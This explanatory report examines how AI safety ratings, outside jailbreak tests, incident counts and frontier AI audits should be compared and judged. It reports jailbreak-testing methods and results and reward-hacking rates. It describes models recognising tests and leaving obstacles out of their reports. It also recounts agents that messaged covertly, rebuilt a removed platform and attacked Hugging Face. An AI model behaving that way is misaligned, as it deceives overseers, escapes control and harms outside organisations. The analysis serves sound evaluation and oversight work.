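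The Institute's grading sheets list survey answers about emergency planning in Alibaba Cloud's entry on safety incidents, although Alibaba Cloud did not respond to the survey. The answers may belong to another company. A mistake like that could affect the ranking, because the scores for fifth and sixth place differ by only 0.01.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It assumes that official company reports are truthful, and it left out the security of model weights because companies disclose so little about it. Leaving it out is reasonable, but it means the rating doesn't cover one of the most important protections.

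Current Harms provides a partial check, because outsiders can run public safety tests without the company's help. On Stanford's HELM Safety tests, which measure how well models avoid harmful answers, Alibaba Cloud's model had the highest average, 0.98 out of 1. Z.ai's model came first on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. Both companies still got a D- overall, more because of missing documents and plans than because of how their models behaved on these tests. One reviewer described passing such tests as "basic functionality".

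### Does the Index suit open models?

Mistral publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The company complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the Index penalises this approach, saying that its customers decide how to deploy the models and can build in the controls they need.

The complaint is fair for one indicator, which measures whether a company stops people from removing its safeguards by training the model further. A company that releases its weights will almost always score badly on it. But companies get credit on another indicator for letting customers run powerful models privately, which favours open models. Mistral could also have met many other indicators without changing how it releases models. It had published no safety framework or whistleblowing policy, and the staff found no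 reported tests for dangerous abilities. Such tests arguably matter more for an open model, since the developer can't withdraw it after release.

Mistral's model also had the worst average on all four sets of public safety tests in the grading sheets, but at least one of those results is questionable. Google DeepMind's model scored 0.00 on one of the five HELM Safety tests, a set of questions about social bias. The staff left this zero out of the model's average, which was 0.87 and would have been 0.70 with the zero included. They counted Mistral's score of 0.14 on the same test, and without it Mistral's average would rise from 0.67 to about 0.81. Both models did worse than random guessing would on multiple-choice questions like these, so the scoring may have failed to recognise their answers. The staff gave no reason in the sheets for treating the two companies differently.

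Even if the reviewers had given Mistral a C instead of an F in Current Harms, its overall score would have risen to 0.66 at most, which is still an F.

Openness doesn't explain the ranking very well either. Z.ai released the weights of its best model and finished above xAI, which did not. Krishan reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, and Sabina Nong, who led evidence collection, warned against reading the results as closed models beating open ones or America beating China.

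### A campaigner as rater

The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. Axios points out that it has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the Index's reviewers share its concerns. The Institute's home page has the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and lists the Index beside its campaigns. One of the Index's indicators gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse that statement while keeping all its safety commitments.

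The Institute replies that outside experts without conflicts of interest do the grading and that it publishes the evidence they used. This answers only part of the objection, because the Institute also picked the experts and wrote the questions.

Dropping Existential Safety, the domain closest to the Institute's own cause, gives a rough test of how much this matters. Based on the published figures, and assuming the Institute rounds down, Anthropic would rise to about 2.9 (B-) and OpenAI to between 2.4 and 2.5 (C+). Google DeepMind would stay at C and Meta at D+. Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could swap places. The Institute's concerns therefore seem to affect the harshness of the grades much more than the ranking. Including some experts who are sceptical of existential risk on the panel would still make the low grades more convincing.

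### What the reviewers' freedom costs

Letting reviewers choose their own weights avoids some of the odd results of a checklist. An expert can decide that one terrible failure outweighs several good policies. But nobody outside the panel can check whether the experts applied that judgement consistently across companies.

The Future of Life Institute lists six companies that now pursue defence work: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. According to its summary, the reviewers explicitly weighed this work only for Anthropic. They may have had a good reason, such as the reports linking Anthropic's model to a strike on a school in Iran. Without the individual grades, readers can't tell how much this lowered Anthropic's score or whether the reviewers were too lenient with the other five.

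The reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation.

Graders who share a set of criteria can still reach very different scores. The Institute borrowed its Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI, whose researchers had given Anthropic's framework 34% in 2025. The Institute's panel gave Anthropic a B-, even after marking down the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause development. Anthropic had replaced its framework between the two assessments, but much of the difference probably comes from what each group thinks a good score means.

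Confidentiality may help reviewers grade honestly, especially if they work with these companies. The Institute could still publish the unrounded domain scores, the number of reviewers for each domain, and the highest and lowest grades, without any names.

### Chinese companies under different rules

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek operate in China, where companies make fewer voluntary promises and pay more attention to government standards, including drafts. The Institute acknowledges that this makes fair comparison difficult. It gave the reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain and let them decide how much to allow for the difference.

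China's rules help Chinese companies on some indicators. All three got credit for marking AI-generated content because a national standard requires it. The rules help less in Risk Assessment, where the Institute found no binding national requirements on frontier risks, and all three companies failed. The problem in Information Sharing is that half of the indicators concern joining or endorsing something, including a reporting scheme run by the G7, which China does not belong to.

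Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the reader uses it for. A buyer who wants to know what a company has shown about catastrophic risk can reasonably hold every company to the same standard, since the risk doesn't depend on where the developer is based. But the grades are a poor guide to whether a Chinese company obeys the rules that apply to it.

### What a one-step difference means

Scores are a better basis for comparison than letter grades. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, although their scores differ by 0.27. Alibaba Cloud and xAI differ by only 0.22, but one passed and the other failed.

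One reviewer can account for much of a gap that size. If four people graded every domain and one of them marked Google DeepMind a full letter lower throughout, its overall score would fall by 0.25, nearly the whole gap between it and OpenAI. With seven reviewers, it would fall by 0.14. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is a little safer, and Anthropic also came first or joint first in every domain as printed. The gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta is the first in the ranking large enough to remain after a serious disagreement on the panel.

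Grades for single domains are even less precise. If the Institute rounds down, a company with a C and a company with a C+ could have almost the same score or be nearly 0.7 points apart. Three companies share a C+ in Risk Assessment, even though the Institute ranks OpenAI first and Google DeepMind slightly behind.

A one-step difference is therefore a reason to check the grading sheets for what one company has published that the other has not. It is too small to justify choosing one supplier over another or saying that a company has become less safe since the last edition, particularly as the indicators and the panel also changed slightly. Larger gaps are better evidence of differences between the companies, but not necessarily between their products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises buyers to treat the Index as a guide to how companies govern themselves,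 and to ask for current test results on the model they plan to use.

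## Comparing outside test results with developers' own figures

Checklists and expert panels depend on what developers publish about themselves, including the test results in their system cards. Several outside groups now regularly check some of those results by testing the same models, and their figures often differ considerably from the developer's.

An outside test result may differ from a developer's own figure because the two sides tested different versions of the model, because they had different safeguards switched on, or because one tried much harder than the other to break it. These conditions could explain every gap described below, so none of those gaps proves that a developer published a false figure. Outside tests have been more useful for comparing developers with each other than for checking their figures. Such comparisons are hard to make from system cards because each company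 chooses its own tests.

### How to make a fair comparison

1. Choose one figure or claim that the developer published, and note its exact wording and date. It has to be specific enough to be wrong. "The model refused 98% of these requests" qualifies, but "our safeguards are robust" does not.
2. Find an outside measure of the same thing. A test of how much a model knows about viruses can't check a claim about how often it refuses questions about them.
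3. Match the model version and the date. Developers release several models with similar names, and they can change a model's safeguards without changing its name.
4. Match the safeguards. Developers often surround a model with filters that block some requests and answers. Ordinary customers get the model with the filters, while an early tester or someone who has downloaded the weights may get it without them.
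5. Match the settings, such as how long the model may reason, how long its answers may be and whether it can use tools.
6. Match the number of attempts and the skill of the people making them.
7. Ask the developer about any gap that remains, before publishing it.

Test results can differ widely depending on the number of attempts. If a jailbreak succeeds 3% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.03)^*n*, or 26% for ten attempts and 95% for a hundred. A developer who reports 3% per attempt and an outside tester who reports 95% over a hundred attempts could therefore both be right about the same model. The formula is only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some requests may never get through.

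If a gap remains after this matching, the developer may have made a mistake. The best check is for one side to rerun the other's test with the same questions and settings. Selective reporting is harder to spot, because every published figure can be accurate. Warning signs include a test that appeared in the last system card but is missing from the new one, or an average that hides a bad result in one category. A rater who can't rule out different test conditions as the cause of the gap should say so and draw no further conclusion.

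### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, notes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers usually compare their safeguards with those of their own previous model. This can show improvement, but not whether one company's safeguards are better than another's. FAR.AI therefore ran the same attacks on flagship models from four developers and published the results in July 2026.

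For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. They built 1,500 attacks from more than 60 known jailbreak techniques. Software put together 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

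Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team began with eight requests per area. If an attack worked on at least half of them, the team tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, on all 72. The team called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
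|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert's skill made a large difference. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%.

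The costs are estimates for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparison than as actual prices. The attack counts alone support a gap of roughly twentyfold or more, which is a weaker claim than the "hundredfold" gap FAR.AI advertised. When 1,000 random attacks produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and Grok 4.5's rate was 6.3%. The rest of the gap in dollars presumably comes from other parts of the estimate, such as what each developer charges for its model.

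In its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI says that it tested the models "under identical conditions". This is nearly true, with two exceptions. Timm and colleagues first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level and the other two models at a high one, and they limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to much shorter answers. Less reasoning generally makes a model easier to break, and cutting an answer short could only hide a harmful one. Both differences favoured the models that did badly, which makes the ranking more convincing.

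The scoring was less reliable for individual counts. Timm and colleagues used an OpenAI model to grade the answers and checked it against human judgements on 600 of them. The model wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If it missed successes at the same rate for every attack, one that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69% and not counted as universal. The true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher, particularly for biology, where the model missed about a third of the successes. The team also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the leaderboard measures whether safeguards can be bypassed, not how much help an attacker would get.

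FAR.AI's results for earlier models show how easily a developer could report selectively. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. A developer with these results could publish only the biology result, which would be accurate.

### GPT-5.5 before and after a fix

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a good case for the matching procedure because three sets of testers reached different results. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak.

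These statements are consistent because they describe different configurations of the same model. The Institute broke the safeguards before OpenAI changed them. It couldn't run the tests needed to verify the final configuration, so at launch the public had only OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 through ordinary customer access in the week of June 29, after the launch, and found no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks or anything else. This is some evidence for OpenAI's account, but they deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and a skilled person with six hours can keep adapting their attack.

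The extra effort could easily matter. Xander Davies of the Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had broken every frontier system they tried, but Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) also describes big differences in how long this took. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, which is a real improvement even though the testers still got through. It is therefore hard to interpret a developer's claim that testers found no jailbreak, or an outsider's claim that they found one, without knowing how many hours they spent.

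### Gray Swan's tracker and the GPT-6.2 Astra system card

FAR.AI's leaderboard covers only misuse by people. Gray Swan, a company that sells safety testing, also measures how AI agents behave while they work for ordinary users. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on December 2 that Gray Swan's tracker had found large differences between leading models and that open-weight models did worst.

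Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Another measures reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete a task, by averaging the share of runs with cheating over 25 ordinary scenarios. Lower scores are better on all three.

| Model | Chemical jailbreaks | Biological jailbreaks | Reward hacking |
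|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models tested. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, three other OpenAI models had the next-lowest rates, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each. Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. Even at 0.8%, an agent would cheat on about eight of every 1,000 similar tasks.

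OpenAI's own account of GPT-6.2 Astra seems less flattering than Gray Swan's scores. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, where OpenAI reports that it adjusted the refusals of both GPT-6.2 models "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Readers might wonder how a model with weakened resistance could score so well.

The two findings are compatible because OpenAI and Gray Swan made different comparisons. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with its own earlier models, while the table above compares it with a rival's model. A model can be slightly easier to break than its predecessor but still much harder to break than a rival's. OpenAI also made its adjustments after it saw the problem, so Gray Swan may have tested the improved version. Checking OpenAI's claim properly would require scores on the same Gray Swan benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra, and for GPT-6.2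 Astra both before and after the adjustments.

The cheating result is harder to interpret. OpenAI reports in the same system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which could lower both Gray Swan's figure and OpenAI's. OpenAI also found both GPT-6.2 models more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An agent could be dishonest in this way without cheating on the task, so a low reward-hacking score doesn't rule it out.

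Another outside test, CheatBench, run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave very different numbers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an 11% chance of cheating, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini was at 75% and Grok at 78%. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must have scored 39% or higher, yet Gray Swan placed four OpenAI models ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

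CheatBench may not have included OpenAI's newest models, and the two groups set different tasks and may define cheating differently. The disagreement between their results is a good reason not to judge a developer by treating any outside figure as the true rate. Both groups found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than Grok, and that ranking is safer to rely on than either percentage.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

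A model could get a perfect score on a jailbreak test by refusing every request. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tries to account for this in its Safety Index, which it introduced in *Toward a safer future* on December 1, 2026. The Index covers 56 models and combines four public evaluations with the firm's own test of whether common jailbreaks can get past a model's refusals.

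The firm gives each model harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects. The score is an average of how often the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. For now, the firm tests only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or child abuse. It has left out bias, manipulation and privacy because the right response depends more on judgement or context.

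Combining two rates makes the Index more useful to a buyer but harder to compare with a system card. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals of harmful requests made up two thirds of the score and answers to harmless ones made up the rest. A model that refused 97% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 88%, as would a model that refused 85% and answered 94%. If the first developer had published its 97% refusal rate, someone might suspect it of exaggerating because the Index score was nine points lower. A fair comparison would use only the refusal rate from the Index, measured on similar requests.

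Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, with whatever filters those include. It runs open models on its own machines without safety filters, to reflect what a determined person could do after downloading one. This is reasonable for measuring misuse, but a company that also sells access to its open model may filter that service. Its published figures could then be much better than its Index score, even if both are accurate.

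The firm developed the list of risks behind the Index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models. About two dozen other organisations, including Gray Swan, supported the work. This broad support may help the Index become a standard, though model makers have a stake in which risks get priority.

### How outside data can mislead

Outside test results go out of date quickly, even when the model's name stays the same. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, repeatedly tests models on 542 biology questions, some that they should refuse and some that they should answer. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the hazardous questions rose from 46% to 74% between two runs. Almost all the refusals in the later run came from a filter around the model, which suggests that Google had added the filter or made it stricter.

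Gemini 3.1 Pro is also one of the models that FAR.AI broke for under $300. SecureBio doesn't give dates for its two runs, so it is unclear whether FAR.AI tested the model before or after the change. Anyone quoting the $278 figure should at least give the week of the test.

SecureBio has also seen safeguards loosen. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous questions in early October 2026 and about 80% a month later. Claude Opus 5.5 kept refusing about 99% of them, but the share of harmless and borderline questions it answered rose from 37.3% on October 29 to 56.7% on November 5.

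The change in Claude Opus 5.5 agrees with Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic wrote there that it had continued to reduce false positives, meaning harmless requests that its safety filters block by mistake. The match is imperfect because the card covers different models, but Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards resembled those on Claude Fable 5.1, its baseline for the claimed reduction. SecureBio's results therefore support Anthropic on the direction of the change, but Anthropic gave no figure to compare with the 19-point rise.

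Public tests have a different weakness, since a model may have seen the questions during training or its developer may have prepared for them. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have already blocked the originals. Four of the five evaluations in the Artificial Analysis Safety Index are public, so a high score could partly reflect preparation. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to avoid this, but readers have to trust that the questions are good. FAR.AI compromised by redacting its public report and offering the full version to governments, developers and established researchers. It also showed the companies the full report before publication so they could correct mistakes.

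Models can also exploit loopholes in a test to get credit without doing the task, and the US standards agency NIST warns evaluators to watch for this. The resulting score would overstate the model's ability, and could make a developer's lower but more careful figure look like an attempt to hide something.

An outsider's setup can also be unfair to a model. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how the two companies tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic admitted that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks that used outside tools. If leading developers can't easily set up each other's models properly, a small nonprofit with ordinary customer access will probably struggle too.

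Ordinary access also limits what anyone can test. FAR.AI measured how models responded to individual attacks, but a developer may also watch for suspicious requests and ban the people who make them. Testing single conversations doesn't measure those defenses. Outsiders with ordinary access also can't test unreleased models, which were involved in many of the recent incidents. An auditor with inside access could examine both the monitoring and the unreleased models.

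Even a well-matched test covers only the situations it includes. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative about other settings. In the same report, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said that evaluations become less accurate as they move from a single model to systems of several agents.

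NPR also found that outside evaluators face possible conflicts of interest and have less power than the companies they assess. Gray Swan has a possible conflict, since its home page displays the logos of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under the words "trusted by". OpenAI's models lead Gray Swan's cheating benchmark. That is a reason to look for the same result from a group that OpenAI doesn't pay, though it isn't evidence of bias.

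### What developers leave unreported

Developers often publish no figure to compare with outside test results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, finds that almost all leading developers publish results on tests of ability, such as coding, but few publish results on standard tests of safety and fairness.

The survey also includes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, the latest edition. That edition added new questions and companies, so the fall doesn't mean that every developer became more secretive. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing resources and what happens after a model's release. What happens after release matters most here, because outside testers find it hard to measure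 with a few thousand test questions.

There is even less public evidence about the safety of products built on the models. Researchers at Cambridge, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere looked at 30 AI agents on the market by December 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026) reports that 25 of the 30 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information on outside testing. A good system card for the underlying model doesn't replace this information, because an agent's tools, memory and planning also affect its safety, as Leon Staufer, one of the researchers, points out.

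Some developers publish no safety test results, even for a major model. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, it did not mention any pre-release safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private. In such cases, the public can see only the results of outside tests.

Outside testers also sometimes leave out information needed for a comparison. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 systems for resistance to jailbreaks and published the results without naming them. Nearly all got a lower grade under attack than in normal use. This is evidence that results from normal use overstate how well safeguards hold, but readers can't compare the grades with developers' own figures because the systems are unnamed.

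### Nineteen incidents or more than eighty

Incident counts depend on definitions even more than test scores do. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors review each report, recorded 362 incidents in all of 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that this monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

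OpenAI has published accounts of some cases in which its agents misbehaved. Fortune had counted 19 by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). California sued the company a month later. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing".

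Nothing made public so far shows that the two numbers count the same thing. If they did, OpenAI would have published less than a quarter of its incidents. California's own descriptions vary. Its complaint refers to losing control of agents, while the attorney general's statement, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), describes one attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent could escape its limits inside OpenAI's network without attacking anyone, or misbehave in ways that nobody would call a loss of control.

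It is also unclear where one incident ends and another begins. The Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* describes the events leading up to the agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In May, agents in separate tests began leaving each other messages. On July 4, changes they had made to an internal system caused an outage. OpenAI removed the agents' messaging platform, but within days the agents had built another, and they later reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Someone could count this as one incident, as three or four, or as hundreds if they counted every agent involved.

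OpenAI's 19 cases would need to average just over four events each to account for the state's count of 80. That is possible if several resemble the Hugging Face case. But NPR reports that the state's count is higher than what OpenAI has disclosed, and California says the company has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. At least some of them probably remain unpublished.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that it had published a technical report, paid for an independent one and notified the organisations affected. In the statements quoted by NPR and The Vanguard USA, OpenAI doesn't dispute the figure of 80 or explain how it counts incidents.

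No court has tested California's allegations. To reconcile the two counts, a rater would need a list from OpenAI with the date of each incident, the model involved, what the agents reached and whether the incident was part of a longer chain. Without that list, a rater can fairly report that California attributes many more incidents to OpenAI than the company has published, but would not be justified in subtracting one count from the other and accusing OpenAI of hiding 61 incidents.

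## Auditing a developer and deciding whether it has failed

An auditor can ask for records that raters and outside testers never see, such as test logs, notes on release decisions and a full list of incidents. Two auditors could still read the same records and reach opposite conclusions, because each has to decide how closely to look and how serious a departure from a commitment must be before it counts as a failure.

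Illinois's SB 315 has rules on who may audit a large frontier developer, what the report must contain and when the developer must publish it. It sets no minimum depth for the audit and doesn't define failure, which leaves both largely to the auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires yearly audits of large online platforms, shows how much the definition of failure matters. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 19 of 23 services got a negative opinion overall in the last full round, even though only 6% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative.

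### Choosing the standard

Under Illinois's SB 315, the developer writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, report on each new model, and send the state summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use. Section 10 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

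Law firms disagree about how much the audit covers. Levi and colleagues and the law firm Cooley describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* mentions only the framework requirements. The statute refers to "the requirements of this Section", which is narrower than the whole Act and a little wider than the framework. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the whistleblower protections are outside that section, so an auditor could skip both. The auditor would still have to examine how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must cover that.

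The auditor can check whether the framework addresses all ten required topics and whether the company did what it promised. But if the auditor thinks the company has set its threshold for dangerous abilities far too high, the Act provides no clear basis for an adverse finding.

The Act also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria yet, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how these audits should work. Several of its authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have some stake in more auditing. The developer and auditor will therefore have to agree on much of the detail in their contract, ideally before anyone has seen the evidence.

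They could also agree to include voluntary commitments. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes how the EU brought two voluntary codes, on hate speech and disinformation, into its platform audits. Companies can still choose whether to sign, but auditors check those that do. A frontier developer could similarly ask its Illinois auditor to check its Seoul or White House commitments.

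### Appointing the auditor

SB 315 requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It doesn't require a licence or approval from the state. A large accounting firm that has hired a few specialists could qualify, and so could a small testing group that can show it knows how to run an audit. Brundage and colleagues expect few organisations to have all the necessary skills, so they suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists and take responsibility for the whole result.

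Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. Owning shares clearly counts as a financial interest. It is less clear whether an auditor has one if it sells consulting services to the developer, or if it employs someone who left the developer last month and still holds its shares.

Brundage and colleagues would go further by limiting consulting, requiring waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. They accept that strict rules could exclude many of the people who understand these models best, and suggest letting recent employees work on narrow technical questions under someone else's lead. The Illinois report must list everyone involved in the audit and any conflicts of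 interest, so readers should be able to judge the auditors' independence partly for themselves.

A developer could hire its first auditor during 2028 and not publish a report until 2029. The duty to have a framework and the duty to hire an auditor both begin on January 1, 2028, so an audit done that month would have almost nothing to examine. The Illinois General Assembly also set no deadline for the auditor to finish.

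Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then. This would give them time to fix weak record-keeping, which is probably the most common problem a first audit would find. But the Act doesn't require developers to publish trial audits, so a company could also use them to find the most lenient auditor.

### Agreeing access

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews, and it is unclear whether "materials" includes the models. An auditor who wants to question engineers or run new tests should have the right to do so written into the contract.

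Developers may require the auditor to work on their premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Some restrictions make sense, since leaked model weights or details of a biological-weapons test could be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues also recommend working on site for the most sensitive material. But an auditor without notes will struggle to explain its conclusion a year later, and nobody else will be able to check it. A reasonable arrangement would let the auditor keep working papers in a secure room at the developer's office.

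Even such restricted access would be a big change for most outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues reviewed what they could see as of December 2025 and found that most assessors had only the access of an ordinary user. A few got early or deeper access. Government institutes, for example, had tried working with some internal documents and with models' written reasoning. Assessors mostly examined models at a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without inviting them back. Few assessors looked at how a company makes safety decisions. The terms were usually confidential, and some companies didn't name their assessors.

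### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | Confidence | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; key staff | Limited: no glaring problems in one system | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, abilities that take skill to draw out, any deliberate concealment |
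| 2 | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of test logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Moderate: mostly based on direct evidence | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years, with continuous monitoring | All models and training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | High: most concealment would come to light | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
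| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Very high: holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought that only Level 1 was achievable, that Level 2 would become achievable by the middle of the year, and that Levels 3 and 4 still needed research. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first Level 1 audits.

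Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and Level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced. Level 1 seems too weak for audits under Illinois's SB 315, which mainly check whether a company follows its own framework. A Level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and can't reliably detect when staff depart from its written commitments. Brundage and colleagues admit that such a review wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards.

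SB 315 doesn't mention levels, but it requires a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff real authority over compliance. That assessment would be hard to do well without the interviews and decision records of Level 2. An auditor could still try to meet the requirement with much less, and the Act doesn't require the report to state how much confidence readers should have in its findings. Anyone commissioning an audit should ask for that statement.

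### Gathering the evidence

Auditors can test a company's controls or its results. Suppose a developer's framework promises safety tests before each release. An auditor testing controls would check whether the release system blocks a model until someone has entered the test results, and whether staff can override the block. Testing results directly, which auditors call substantive testing, would mean comparing the date of each release that year with the dates in the test logs.

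Testing controls is cheaper than substantive testing and gives some evidence about releases the auditor didn't examine, but it only works if the controls are good. In the EU audits, KPMG found that auditors often switched to substantive testing of platforms' compliance departments because the controls they needed didn't exist. The auditor of Zalando, an online fashion shop, never considered the company's controls sufficient to support an opinion. AI developers' controls are probably no more mature, so their first auditors should expect to do a lot of substantive testing.

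The best evidence for a model's test results comes from rerunning some of the developer's tests. A Level 2 auditor would rerun a sample and also check that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor should choose the sample, and should prefer records generated automatically at the time to summaries that staff wrote for the audit.

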